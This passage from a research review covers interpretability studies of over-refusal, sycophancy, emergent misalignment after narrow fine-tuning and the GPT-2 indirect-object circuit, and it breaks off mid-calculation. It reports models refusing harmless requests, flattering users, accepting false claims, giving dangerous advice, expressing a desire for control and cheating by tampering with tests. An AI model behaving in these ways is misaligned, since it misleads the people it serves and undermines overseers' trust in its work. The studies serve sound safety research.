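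The separation of harm from refusal is less detailed but more useful to the programmer. It suggests a two-step algorithm, in which the model first assesses the request and then decides whether to answer, and it suggests where that algorithm can go wrong. Nobody has yet explained the first step, which may not be a single process. Zhao and colleagues found that harm directions vary more between kinds of harm than refusal directions do, and *Harmfulness directions in OLMo*, an exploratory report on an open model, also found no single direction for all kinds.

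### Two causes of excessive refusal

A model that refuses a harmless question might have wrongly registered it as harmful, or might have registered it as harmless and refused anyway. XSTest can't distinguish these cases, because the model refuses in both.

Zhao and colleagues' results point to the second explanation for many of the refusals they studied, since activations at the end of the refused harmless requests still resembled those for other harmless requests. In lexical overfitting, then, a word like "kill" may trigger a refusal without making the model treat the whole question as harmful.

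*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) argues that when a model answers a request it should have refused, the remedy depends on the cause. If the model no longer detects the harm, it needs more or better safety training data. If it detects the harm but doesn't refuse, developers need to repair the link between detection and refusal. The researchers tried to tell these cases apart with a probe, but withdrew the result because they had only correlational evidence that the probe worked. They reported the model's behaviour instead.

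Zhao and colleagues used the harm signal to build a safety filter that can flag harmful requests the model is about to answer and harmless ones it is about to refuse. The filter performed about as well as or better than Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained for the purpose. *HARC* (2026) ties the separate harm and refusal directions more closely together during training, so that a model that detects harm is more likely to refuse.

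Weakening the general refusal direction is a poor way to reduce excessive refusal. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) studied a Llama model that sometimes refused to translate a sentence, or to say whether its tone was positive, because the sentence mentioned something dangerous. Removing the general direction reduced correct refusals more than mistaken ones. The direction for mistaken refusals differed from task to task. Adjusting the activations separately for each task eliminated these refusals and preserved more of the correct ones.

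Maskey and colleagues also found that probes could distinguish mistaken from correct refusals almost perfectly from the first layer. They acknowledge that this may reflect differences in wording, since the two sets of prompts came from different sources. They also found that requests the model wrongly refused had activations close to those for answered requests of the same task. This is harder to reconcile with Zhao and colleagues' finding that refused requests resemble each other by the end of the prompt. The choice of prompts may explain the discrepancy. Translating a sentence and breaking a cipher are such different tasks that the difference between them may hide the smaller one between answering and refusing.

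## Sycophancy in answers and in activations

Developers deliberately train chat models to refuse some requests, but they didn't intend to make models sycophantic, so researchers first had to define the behaviour and show that it existed. A sycophantic model tells users what they seem to want to hear, even when it isn't true. Perez and colleagues devised early tests of this in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), where language models wrote many of the questions. An imaginary user revealed a view on politics, philosophy or AI research, then asked a multiple-choice question about the subject. The questions had no agreed answer, so the researchers checked whether the model's choice followed the user's view, and found that it often did.

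Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, gave these tests to Google's PaLM models. Sycophancy increased with model size, up to 540 billion parameters, and with training to follow instructions. The researchers also tested the models on false sums. Models that could identify a sum as wrong still accepted it if the user did.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, on more realistic tasks:

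| What the user does | What the assistants did |
|---|---|
| Asks for feedback on a poem, argument or solution, and mentions liking or disliking it | Gave more positive feedback if the user liked it and more negative feedback if not |
| Replies to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" | Often backed down. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions |
| Tentatively suggests a wrong answer | Became less accurate, by up to 27% for Llama 2 |
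| Asks about a famous poem but names the wrong poet | Often repeated the error, even for poems they could attribute correctly |

### The role of human preferences

Sharma and colleagues suspected that training on human preferences between answers caused the sycophancy. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's views. They then fitted a statistical model to predict from these features which answer people had preferred. The model was right for 71.3% of new pairs. Agreement with the user was one of the best predictors, although people also favoured truthful answers. No single feature changed the chance that people would prefer an answer by more than about 6 percentage points.

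Developers use such judgements to train a preference model, which then scores an assistant's answers during further training. Sharma and colleagues tested Claude 2's preference model on answers to 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time.

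Human preferences are unlikely to be the only cause, because Claude 2 was already sycophantic before this stage of training. During it, Claude 2 began to give biased feedback and repeat errors about poets more often. But when the researchers instead generated up to 32 answers with an earlier model and kept the one the preference model scored highest, the model repeated fewer errors about poets and gave in less to wrong suggestions. The forms of sycophancy did not all rise and fall together, an early behavioural sign that they might have more than one cause.

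*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examines the explanation using three human preference datasets, including the one Sharma and colleagues used. On average, people preferred slightly more validating answers, but ties were common, and the preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. Preference data can therefore encourage sycophancy in some situations without rewarding flattery everywhere.

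### OpenAI's withdrawn update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

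The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first explanation, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. Researchers had published sycophancy tests years earlier, but OpenAI had not included any in its pre-release checks. The published tests might have missed part of the problem, since a model that corrects false claims could still encourage someone's anger.

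Later behavioural tests covered longer conversations. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) tested how soon 17 models gave in to repeated pressure and how often they changed their position. Training models to be assistants made them more sycophantic. Larger models and those trained to reason resisted better, whereas Wei and colleagues had found that larger PaLM models were more sycophantic. The two studies used different models and tests, so their results don't necessarily conflict.

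### From test questions to a steering vector

Mechanistic researchers began with the behavioural tests. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) used two sets of Perez and colleagues' questions, on politics and on AI language research. They gave the model each question twice, once followed by the letter of the sycophantic answer and once by the letter of the other answer. They averaged the difference in activations between the two letters over many questions, then steered the model with the resulting vector at every position after the user's prompt.

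The effect was clearer in written answers than on the kind of question used to make the vector:

| Test | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the sycophantic option (13-billion-parameter Llama 2) | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Sycophancy of written answers, as rated by GPT-4 (7-billion-parameter Llama 2) | 0.26 | 0.58 | 1.26 |

In the multiple-choice test, even adding the vector slightly reduced sycophancy. Ratings of written answers moved in the expected directions but stayed very low on a scale up to 10. In one example, a user proposed eating only dessert at every meal. The model called this a great idea with the vector added, and warned about sugar and fat with it subtracted.

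### From a description to a persona vector

In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues automated the process so that it could start from a written description of a trait, such as sycophancy or a tendency to invent facts. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe the steps:

1. Turn the description into instructions that encourage the trait and opposite instructions that discourage it.
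2. Have the model answer the same questions under both kinds of instruction, for example 20 questions with five wordings of each instruction.
3. Have another model score every answer for the trait and for coherence, and discard answers that don't fit.
4. Take the difference between the two sets' average activations, measured over all the words of the remaining answers.

A researcher can then track the trait by measuring how far a model's activations lie along the vector. Chen, Arditi and colleagues found that their vectors predicted the personality changes that fine-tuning produced, as *Where is the Mind?* (2026) recounts, and could also control them. Developers can use the same measurement to find training data likely to cause an unwanted change. (Similar vectors matter in research on models that become broadly harmful after narrow training.)

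Moskvoretskii and colleagues looked for the origin of these vectors in saved copies of OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They could extract usable vectors after about 0.22% of the initial training on text, and vectors from early copies still steered the finished assistant. The model could therefore represent a sycophantic character long before it learned from human preferences. Preference training then made it harder to steer towards sycophancy, so such training does not always encourage sycophancy.

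### Preventing a change during training

Chen, Arditi and colleagues also used the vectors for preventative steering, in which researchers add a trait's vector during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards. Adding the vector makes the model less likely to learn the trait. Suppose the training examples would normally push a model's activations 4 units towards sycophancy. If the researchers add all 4 units, the weights don't need to change to produce them, and the model should return to normal when the researchers stop. If they add only 3, the model still has to learn the last unit.

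Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested preventative steering on three open models. Ordinary fine-tuning on examples of sycophancy or invented facts raised the models' scores for the trait from 4–34% to 89–100%. With the strongest preventative steering they tried, the sycophancy scores were 27.9%, 59.8% and 76.4%, so the method prevented only part of the change, and in one model a rather small part.

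General knowledge scores hardly changed, but the models responded differently to harmful requests. In the largest model, preventative steering against sycophancy raised compliance with XSTest's unsafe requests from 42% to 59%, though results on a different safety test improved slightly. Tang and colleagues ran each condition only once, so the exact figures are uncertain. The results still show that a vector for one trait can affect other behaviour, and that a single safety test may not reveal how.

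### What a vector from a loose definition measures

Someone who asks for "sycophantic" answers may get agreement with false claims, flattery or both. Suppose that agreeing with a false claim shifts a model's activations by (2, 0) and flattery shifts them by (0, 2). If half the examples show one and half the other, the average difference is

½ × (2, 0) + ½ × (0, 2) = (1, 1).

Adding this vector makes the model both agree and flatter more. However, it is a poor measuring tool because its dot product with either shift is 2, so a developer who saw the reading rise could not tell which behaviour had become more common.

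Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, use a similar argument to explain why earlier steering worked without separating the two behaviours. They defined three kinds of response:

- Sycophantic agreement means repeating a user's false claim, such as 18 − 12 = 5.
- Genuine agreement means repeating a true one, such as 18 − 12 = 6.
- Sycophantic praise means flattering the user, whether or not the claim is true.

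The main experiments used only questions that the model reliably answered correctly when the user expressed no view, so that errors from ignorance would not count as sycophancy. The researchers introduced the user as a mathematics professor so that calling the user brilliant for subtracting 12 from 18 would clearly be excessive praise.

In the early layers of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. By layer 25 the similarity had fallen to about 0.07. In all layers, the praise direction was nearly at right angles to both. Steering towards sycophantic agreement raised the rate of that behaviour by 16.6 percentage points on average across layers and changed the rates of the others by at most about 1 point. Two smaller models gave broadly similar results.

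The separation of praise is not very surprising, because the researchers had added flattering sentences to the answers. The separation of the two kinds of agreement is more informative, because the model repeats the user's claim in both. However, the direction for sycophantic agreement might partly represent that the model is saying something false, and Vennemeyer and colleagues do not settle how this direction relates to honesty.

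Effects were smaller on Sharma and colleagues' harder questions. The Qwen model agreed with users' misinformation 49.8% of the time, and steering changed this to 45.3% or 52.7%, depending on the direction. Genuine agreement hardly changed. These questions contained no praise, so they could not test the praise direction properly.

### Further divisions and a failed search

Studies from 2026 support dividing sycophancy into types but disagree about where the divisions lie. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compared giving in to a user on a fact with adopting a user's opinion. In Google's Gemma 3, the directions for the two had a similarity of 0.84, and a probe trained on one also worked well on the other. In Llama 3.1, the similarity was −0.11 and the probes transferred poorly. A behavioural distinction can therefore match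 an internal one in one model but not in another.

The distinction also gave Baez and colleagues better control over Llama. With a combined vector, they could get sycophancy no lower than 11% for facts and 14% for opinions without spoiling the answers. With separate vectors, they reached 9% and 7%.

Researchers can also divide a behaviour into too many mechanisms. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) used personality research to define three motives for sycophancy: warmth, a wish for approval and fear of conflict. They instructed a model to act on each motive, and probes on its activations told the motives apart perfectly. A classifier given only the answers was right 57.8% of the time. The probes may have detected the instructions rather than the motives, although they still did well when the situation alone suggested the motive. Removing the directions specific to each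 motive barely changed the model's output, so the evidence that these are three separate mechanisms is weak.

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, looked for a direction that predicts when a model will abandon a correct answer under pressure. The two models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, switched to a wrong answer about 42% of the time. The researchers scored each candidate direction by how often it ranked a case of giving in above a case of standing firm, so guessing would score 0.5. An early attempt scored 0.81 on the examples used to find the direction, but only 0.53 on new questions. With more data, the best scores on new questions were 0.58 and 0.55. The same method perfectly detected whether the user had challenged the answer, which shows that it could find a strong direction when one existed.

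This need not contradict the successful studies, which used larger models and took activations at the end of the response, when the model had already agreed or disagreed. Aamir and Bin Adil took activations just before the response began, so they had to predict sycophancy, which is harder than recognising it in a finished answer.

Even successful steering doesn't show that a vector represents sycophancy. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) tests vectors for general roles such as a sceptic or a judge. In one model, selected role vectors reduced sycophancy 68% as much as a vector made by Panickssery and colleagues' method, and in another, 98% as much. The role vectors pointed in quite different directions from that vector. They may make a model more critical in general, and so less inclined to agree.

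### Which categories came first

Behavioural research came first in this case, and it supplied the questions for the first sycophancy vector and most of the later distinctions. Vennemeyer and colleagues, Baez and colleagues, and Jain and colleagues all chose their categories before looking for them in activations, and none found a new kind of sycophancy by examining activations first.

Mechanistic work showed which distinctions mattered inside particular models and led to at least one better behavioural test. Vennemeyer and colleagues built a test of praise in realistic conversations because they had no good one. It accounts for the user's likely ability and the quality of their work. Their *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) reports excessive praise in 53.9% of GPT-5.4's answers on moral reasoning tasks and 67.7% of DeepSeek V4 Flash's.

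Researchers still measure very different things and call them all sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists agreement with factual errors, approval of a user's conduct in a personal conflict, support for political views and failure to question how a user frames a problem. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) covers a subtler form, in which a model describes a news story from the user's political perspective without saying that it agrees.

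*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) uses people's ratings of conversations to separate three aspects of sycophancy, and finds that people respond well to excitement but not to obsequiousness. A vector made from a general description of sycophancy could easily mix the two, so subtracting it might remove some of the excitement that users like along with the obsequiousness.

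## Emergent misalignment after narrow fine-tuning

In early 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with Python code and the assistant supplies code with an undisclosed security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also gave hostile answers on subjects unrelated to programming. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that these answers included praise for Nazis, lies about factual questions and dangerous medical advice. Betley and colleagues found the effect by accident and called it emergent misalignment. Misaligned behaviour here means behaviour that another language model judges to conflict with human values.

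The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked because the results were interesting, but 6% of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. The lower figure is the fairer estimate, and it is still surprising for a model fine-tuned only on code.

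Betley and colleagues used two controls to narrow down the cause before anyone looked inside the model. In one, they fine-tuned models on the same user requests paired with secure code. These models did not become broadly misaligned, so neither fine-tuning in general nor the programming requests could explain the effect.

In the other control, they kept the insecure code but had users request it for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security class. These models also seemed well behaved, so learning to produce insecure code was not enough to cause the effect. Betley and colleagues suggested that the implied intention mattered. An assistant has an innocent reason to write vulnerable code for a teacher, but not to slip it into a stranger's program.

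Dubiński and colleagues later corrected this second result. They trained GPT-4.1 on the same legitimate requests and found almost no misalignment on ordinary questions. When they added a note that the user was preparing materials for a class, the rate rose to 7.1%. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same note, and GPT-4o reached only 0.3%. Including a legitimate reason in the training data had therefore confined GPT-4.1's misalignment to prompts that resembled that data.

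### Comparing the model before and after

In June 2025, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI published a mechanistic explanation, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They first showed that the effect also occurred outside code. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight other areas, including health, law and car maintenance, and each caused more misalignment than insecure code did. After training on bad advice about cars, for example, the model suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones.

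Emergent misalignment was about as strong in a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests, so it can't just be a loss of safety training. It also appeared when the team trained the reasoning model o3-mini by rewarding wrong answers. A reward is a single number, so the model could not have picked up a malicious style by copying someone else's text.

To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, the team used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, trained on the model's activations for ordinary text. The comparison, known as model diffing, had four steps:

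1. Run the model on 44 of Betley and colleagues' questions before and after fine-tuning, and record each feature's average activation.
2. Rank the features by how much they increased, and keep the top 1,000.
3. Steer with each of these, and keep the ten that best produce misalignment in the original model and reduce it in the fine-tuned ones.
4. Read the texts on which these ten are most active to work out what they respond to.

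The strongest feature, which the team named "toxic persona", was most active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters. It also responded to prompts that try to get around a chatbot's rules by giving it a role to play. Several of the other features responded to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice. Adding the toxic persona direction made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

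Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text. Fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the characters who would give them, because this lowers the training loss, and those characters also behave badly in other situations. The written reasoning of the retrained o3-mini offers some support, since it sometimes included references to taking on a "bad boy" persona.

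The questions for this search came from the earlier behavioural discovery, but nobody had to guess beforehand that sarcasm or toxic characters would be involved. When the OpenAI team ranked features by their change on the fine-tuning data instead of the 44 questions, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. This fits the Google DeepMind team's view of sparse autoencoders as tools for discovery, but the OpenAI team still needed a behavioural test to establish which features mattered.

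Steering with different features produced different kinds of bad answers, so Wang and colleagues tested the fine-tuned models for more categories of bad answer. Models trained on insecure code more often expressed a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice more often gave harmful advice. No single feature reproduced the full pattern of any fine-tuned model, and the team said it did not know how the features work together.

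### Small models and a shared direction

Turner, Soligo and colleagues looked for the simplest setting in which emergent misalignment occurs. They trained small open models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless recommendations about extreme sports. The effect appeared in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. A 14-billion-parameter model could give misaligned answers 40% of the time while staying coherent 99% of the time.

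They could even produce it by training a tiny addition to one table of weights, *W*. For an input *x*, the altered table outputs

*Wx* + (*a* · *x*)*b*.

Training a rank-1 adapter keeps *W* fixed and adjusts only the lists *a* and *b*. The list *a* determines how strongly the adapter responds to an input, and *b* is the direction it adds. Since the adapter can add only one direction at that point in the network, a single direction can evidently be enough to cause broad misalignment.

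Soligo and colleagues then subtracted a model's average activations for aligned answers from those for misaligned answers. Adding the resulting direction to an aligned model made it misaligned, and removing the direction reduced misalignment in several differently trained models. Directions from models trained on different kinds of bad advice were very similar, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8.

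Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for shared components as well. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model separately on each of the three kinds of advice and ranked 368 attention heads by how far each pushed activations towards misalignment. Three heads were in the top five every time. Replacing the outputs of each model's top five with those of the original model had a large effect:

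| Training data | Misaligned answers | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing five random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

This is good causal evidence, though it comes from one small model and nine questions.

Turner and colleagues also reported a sudden transition during fine-tuning, reminiscent of the phase changes seen in pretraining. They followed the adapter's direction *v* and measured how sharply its path turned at each step *t*, using

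cos(*v*ₜ₋₅ − *v*ₜ, *v*ₜ₊₅ − *v*ₜ).

If *v* moves in a straight line, from (0, 0) through (1, 0) to (2, 0), the two differences point in opposite directions and the result is −1. If it goes from (0, 0) through (1, 0) to (1, 1), it turns at a right angle and the result is 0. Turner and colleagues saw a sharp turn linked to the start of misaligned behaviour.

The turn has not proved to be a reliable sign of misalignment. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated the experiment with financial advice and found a turn around step 200, but it did not coincide with a change in the model's answers. When they trained the model alternately on good and bad advice, the path turned repeatedly, whether behaviour was improving or getting worse.

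### Early warnings and quick repairs

The toxic persona feature looks more useful as a warning of misalignment. When Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of good and bad examples, the feature became more active with only 5% bad examples, while the model still scored 0% for misalignment. Misaligned answers appeared once bad examples made up 25% of the health data or 75% of the code data.

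Dubiński and colleagues later found that some of those clean scores may have been misleading. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations, and it seemed almost perfectly aligned even when 90% of the examples were insecure code. But when a system prompt asked for answers in the form of a Python string, 25% of the answers were misaligned. Even models trained with only 5% insecure code gave some misaligned answers in this format. The feature may therefore have detected a real change that the standard questions missed.

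The effect also seemed easy to reverse. About 120 examples of secure code reduced misalignment in OpenAI's model to 0.1%, and a similar number of correct answers about health reduced it to 0.5%. This retraining required no knowledge of the features. But the reversal may be incomplete. Dubiński and colleagues found that a model retrained on 10,000 good conversations was still misaligned 0.41% of the time with the Python prompt, about ten times the rate without that prompt.

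In a study by Rao and colleagues, a misaligned model seemed to recover after training on about 40 good examples and then resisted further bad training. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and bad training could make the model misaligned again.

### Competing explanations

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the effect is ordinary generalisation from training data and that talk of an evil persona is misleading. They averaged the original model's activations on the fine-tuning prompts, then measured how far each of 822 other prompts was from this average. After fine-tuning, the model gave more harmful answers to the closer prompts. The average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, where −1 would mean a perfect ranking. That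 figure somewhat overstates the relationship, because they averaged scores over groups of prompts and reported the best layer for each model. Still, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that activations recorded before fine-tuning could predict how aligned the answers would be afterwards.

Li and colleagues found that the same material caused about half as much misalignment on average when it was written as code rather than as advice. The format also affected the supposedly shared direction. In one model, the directions from medical and financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction lowered its misalignment from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3%. The direction Soligo and colleagues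 found is therefore common to similar datasets but not to every case of emergent misalignment.

Li and colleagues tested the persona explanation by telling unmodified models to be evil. The harmfulness of these models' answers showed no consistent relationship with distance from the training data. This is a good argument against the idea that fine-tuning switches a model to one evil character in every context. It is a weaker argument against a persona that becomes active mainly in familiar contexts, which is how Dubiński and colleagues interpret their results.

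Neither account fully explains why a model doesn't just learn the narrow task. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), Soligo and colleagues have since argued that general misalignment is a more stable, lower-loss solution than misalignment confined to one subject. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) instead attributes at least some cases to training a model against its own beliefs.

Schreiber and Goldstein emphasise the length of training. In the open models they studied, misalignment appeared after the model had learned most of the coding task. Stopping before misalignment appeared preserved 93% of task performance on average. This is useful to developers, but it does not explain why longer training makes a model misaligned.

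Explanations that rely on weight changes also have a counterexample. *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that a model gave misaligned answers 1–24% of the time after reading 16 bad examples in its prompt. Telling the model to put safety first reduced the effect, while telling it to follow the context increased it. Betley and colleagues found no such effect in GPT-4o with up to 256 examples of insecure code, so the subject of the examples probably matters here too.

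### Newer models and realistic training

Fine-tuning on insecure code has a weak effect on most open models. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the original result in GPT-4o but found consistent misalignment in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. They concluded that larger models are more vulnerable. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found no clear relationship with size, but their largest model had 70 billion parameters.

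Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and tested eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination. They measured each change as a share of the possible increase:

change = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before).

If a model deceives 60% of the time before fine-tuning and 80% afterwards, the change is the increase of 0.2 divided by the largest possible increase, 0.4, which gives 0.5. The average change was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, the most affected model, but only 0.079 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, the two newest. The result for Qwen3.8 may be a product of the method, because the adapters changed the attention weights in only 16 of its 64 layers. Gemma-4 was less vulnerable overall than its predecessors, but it still had a change of 0.425 for deception. These results don't show that new models are generally safe, and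 none of these studies tested the leading closed models of late 2026.

The benchmark also showed that a single score can miss differences in behaviour. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on Betley and colleagues' eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.2 on at least one behaviour. Fine-tuning on insecure code gave an average score of zero on those questions across the eight models, but it increased discrimination by 0.18.

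Reward hacking is a more realistic danger than training a model on 6,000 bad answers, which developers would not normally do. In reward hacking, a model learns to cheat on its training tasks, for example by tampering with the tests that check its code. In 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to cheat in the company's coding environments also became misaligned in other settings.

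In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) tried to reproduce this at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models. The models usually learned to cheat when the prompt described how, but the misalignment that followed was inconsistent. One version of OLMo 3 acted badly in 65% of trials testing whether it would frame a colleague, but gave misaligned answers to only 2.5% of Betley and colleagues' questions. In one setting, the largest model became less misaligned after learning to cheat.

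MacDiarmid and colleagues found that they could greatly reduce the misalignment by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. This method resembles the control in which users had a legitimate reason to ask for insecure code, and has a similar weakness. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions when a prompt asked for them. When later given the same prompt, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 11.6% of the time if it had been trained on its own wrong answers, and 21.6% of the time if another model had written them.

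## Circuits for tasks that were loosely described

Researchers found the best-studied circuit in a language model by studying a task they had chosen partly because a simple algorithm could solve it. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-2 small unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object. They made the sentences by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and the model gave the correct name a higher probability than the other name 99.3% of the time.

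A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out any that appear twice and giving the one that remains. Wang and colleagues looked for attention heads that carry out these steps. The templates served as the description of the behaviour, because the researchers did not begin with a broader survey of how the model handles indirect objects.

### What the heads do

They worked backwards from the output. They replaced one head's activations at a time with those from a sentence containing three different names, and measured how much this weakened the preference for "Mary". They then searched for earlier heads that influenced the ones they had found. The resulting circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads:

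| Kind of head | What it does in the example |
|---|---|
| Duplicate token | At the second "John", finds the first one and passes on its position |
| Previous token | Adds information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Induction | At the second "John", uses that information to find the first one |
| S-inhibition | At the final "to", steers the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | At the final "to", attends to "Mary" and raises its probability |
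| Negative name mover | Lowers the probability of the name it attends to |
| Backup name mover | Copies the name if the usual name movers are missing |

When the researchers removed all the name movers, performance fell by only 5%, because backup heads unexpectedly took over. The circuit leaves out the feed-forward layers, although the model could not do the task when the researchers removed every one after the first.

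### Three tests for a circuit

A model gives each word a score before converting the scores into probabilities. Wang and colleagues measured performance as the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John", and this difference averaged 3.56. To run the circuit on its own, they replaced each activation outside it with its average over sentences with three different names. These averages keep information about a sentence's grammar but not about which name it repeats.

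Faithfulness measures how closely the circuit alone matches the full model. The circuit's average was 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, so it recovered 87% of the model's performance.

To be complete, a circuit must also include everything the model uses. If a model has two identical routes to the answer, a circuit with only one of them is perfectly faithful, but when researchers remove that route from both the circuit and the model, the circuit fails and the model still works. To test for this, Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from both and compared the results. The results differed little when they removed random sets of heads or all the heads of one kind, but a search for the worst sets found gaps of up to 3.09, so the circuit was incomplete.

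Minimality requires every head in the circuit to affect performance, but the threshold was low. A head passed if removing it, usually after removing similar heads, changed performance by at least 1% of the original difference.

### Changing the sentences

The circuit led to a prediction about behaviour. If the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, it should struggle when both names are repeated. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two mentions of John. GPT-2 small then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. But the three-step algorithm would cross out both names, so it can't explain why the model was still right 77% of the time.

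In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) ran the circuit by itself on similar sentences. The circuit outperformed the full model, with a faithfulness of 129%, or 259% when "Mary" appeared three times. The test itself produced this result, because averaging out everything outside the circuit left the second "John" as the only word that could reach the duplicate token heads, so the circuit always steered away from "John". When they searched for a new circuit on the sentences with both names repeated, they found the same heads with ten more connections, and this circuit recovered 77% of the model's performance.

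GPT-2 small's ability also varies a great deal with wording. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, measured its accuracy on several versions of the task:

| Version | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer named first | When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to | 98.8% |
| Answer named second | When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to | 99.6% |
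| Passive | When Mary and John went to the store, John was given a drink by | 94.8% |
| Extra clause | "Mary was talking on the phone" added before "John gave a drink to" | 68.4% |
| Three people | Sam goes to the store too, and John and Mary together give him a drink | 60.8% |

Other researchers report about 80% (*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026)) and only 57% (*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026)), presumably because they used different prompts. The second paper concludes that GPT-2 small does not solve the task at all.

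The model seems to process the first two versions in the table differently, although they look equally easy. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt that the model answered correctly. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups according to which name came first. An important name mover head was active in both groups but received different information in each. When the answer came second, four earlier heads marked it as the second item in a pair, and the name mover responded to that mark. When the answer came first, the name mover relied on more general cues about sentence structure. A language model wrote these descriptions of the signals, so they are only suggestive. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, the circuits grouped by template wording instead.

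### Changing the measure

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) tested the same circuit in different ways. Wang and colleagues had removed whole heads outside the circuit. Removing individual connections instead gave much higher scores, with a median well above 100% in one version of the test. Scores fell when the researchers replaced activations with those from a single other sentence instead of an average, or when they ignored the positions at which each head was supposed to act. Some combinations gave scores below zero, which means the circuit rated the wrong name as more likely than the right one.

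Even the order of the arithmetic matters. Suppose that the full model's score differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. Averaging first gives

(2 + 2) / (4 + 1) = 80%,

while calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives

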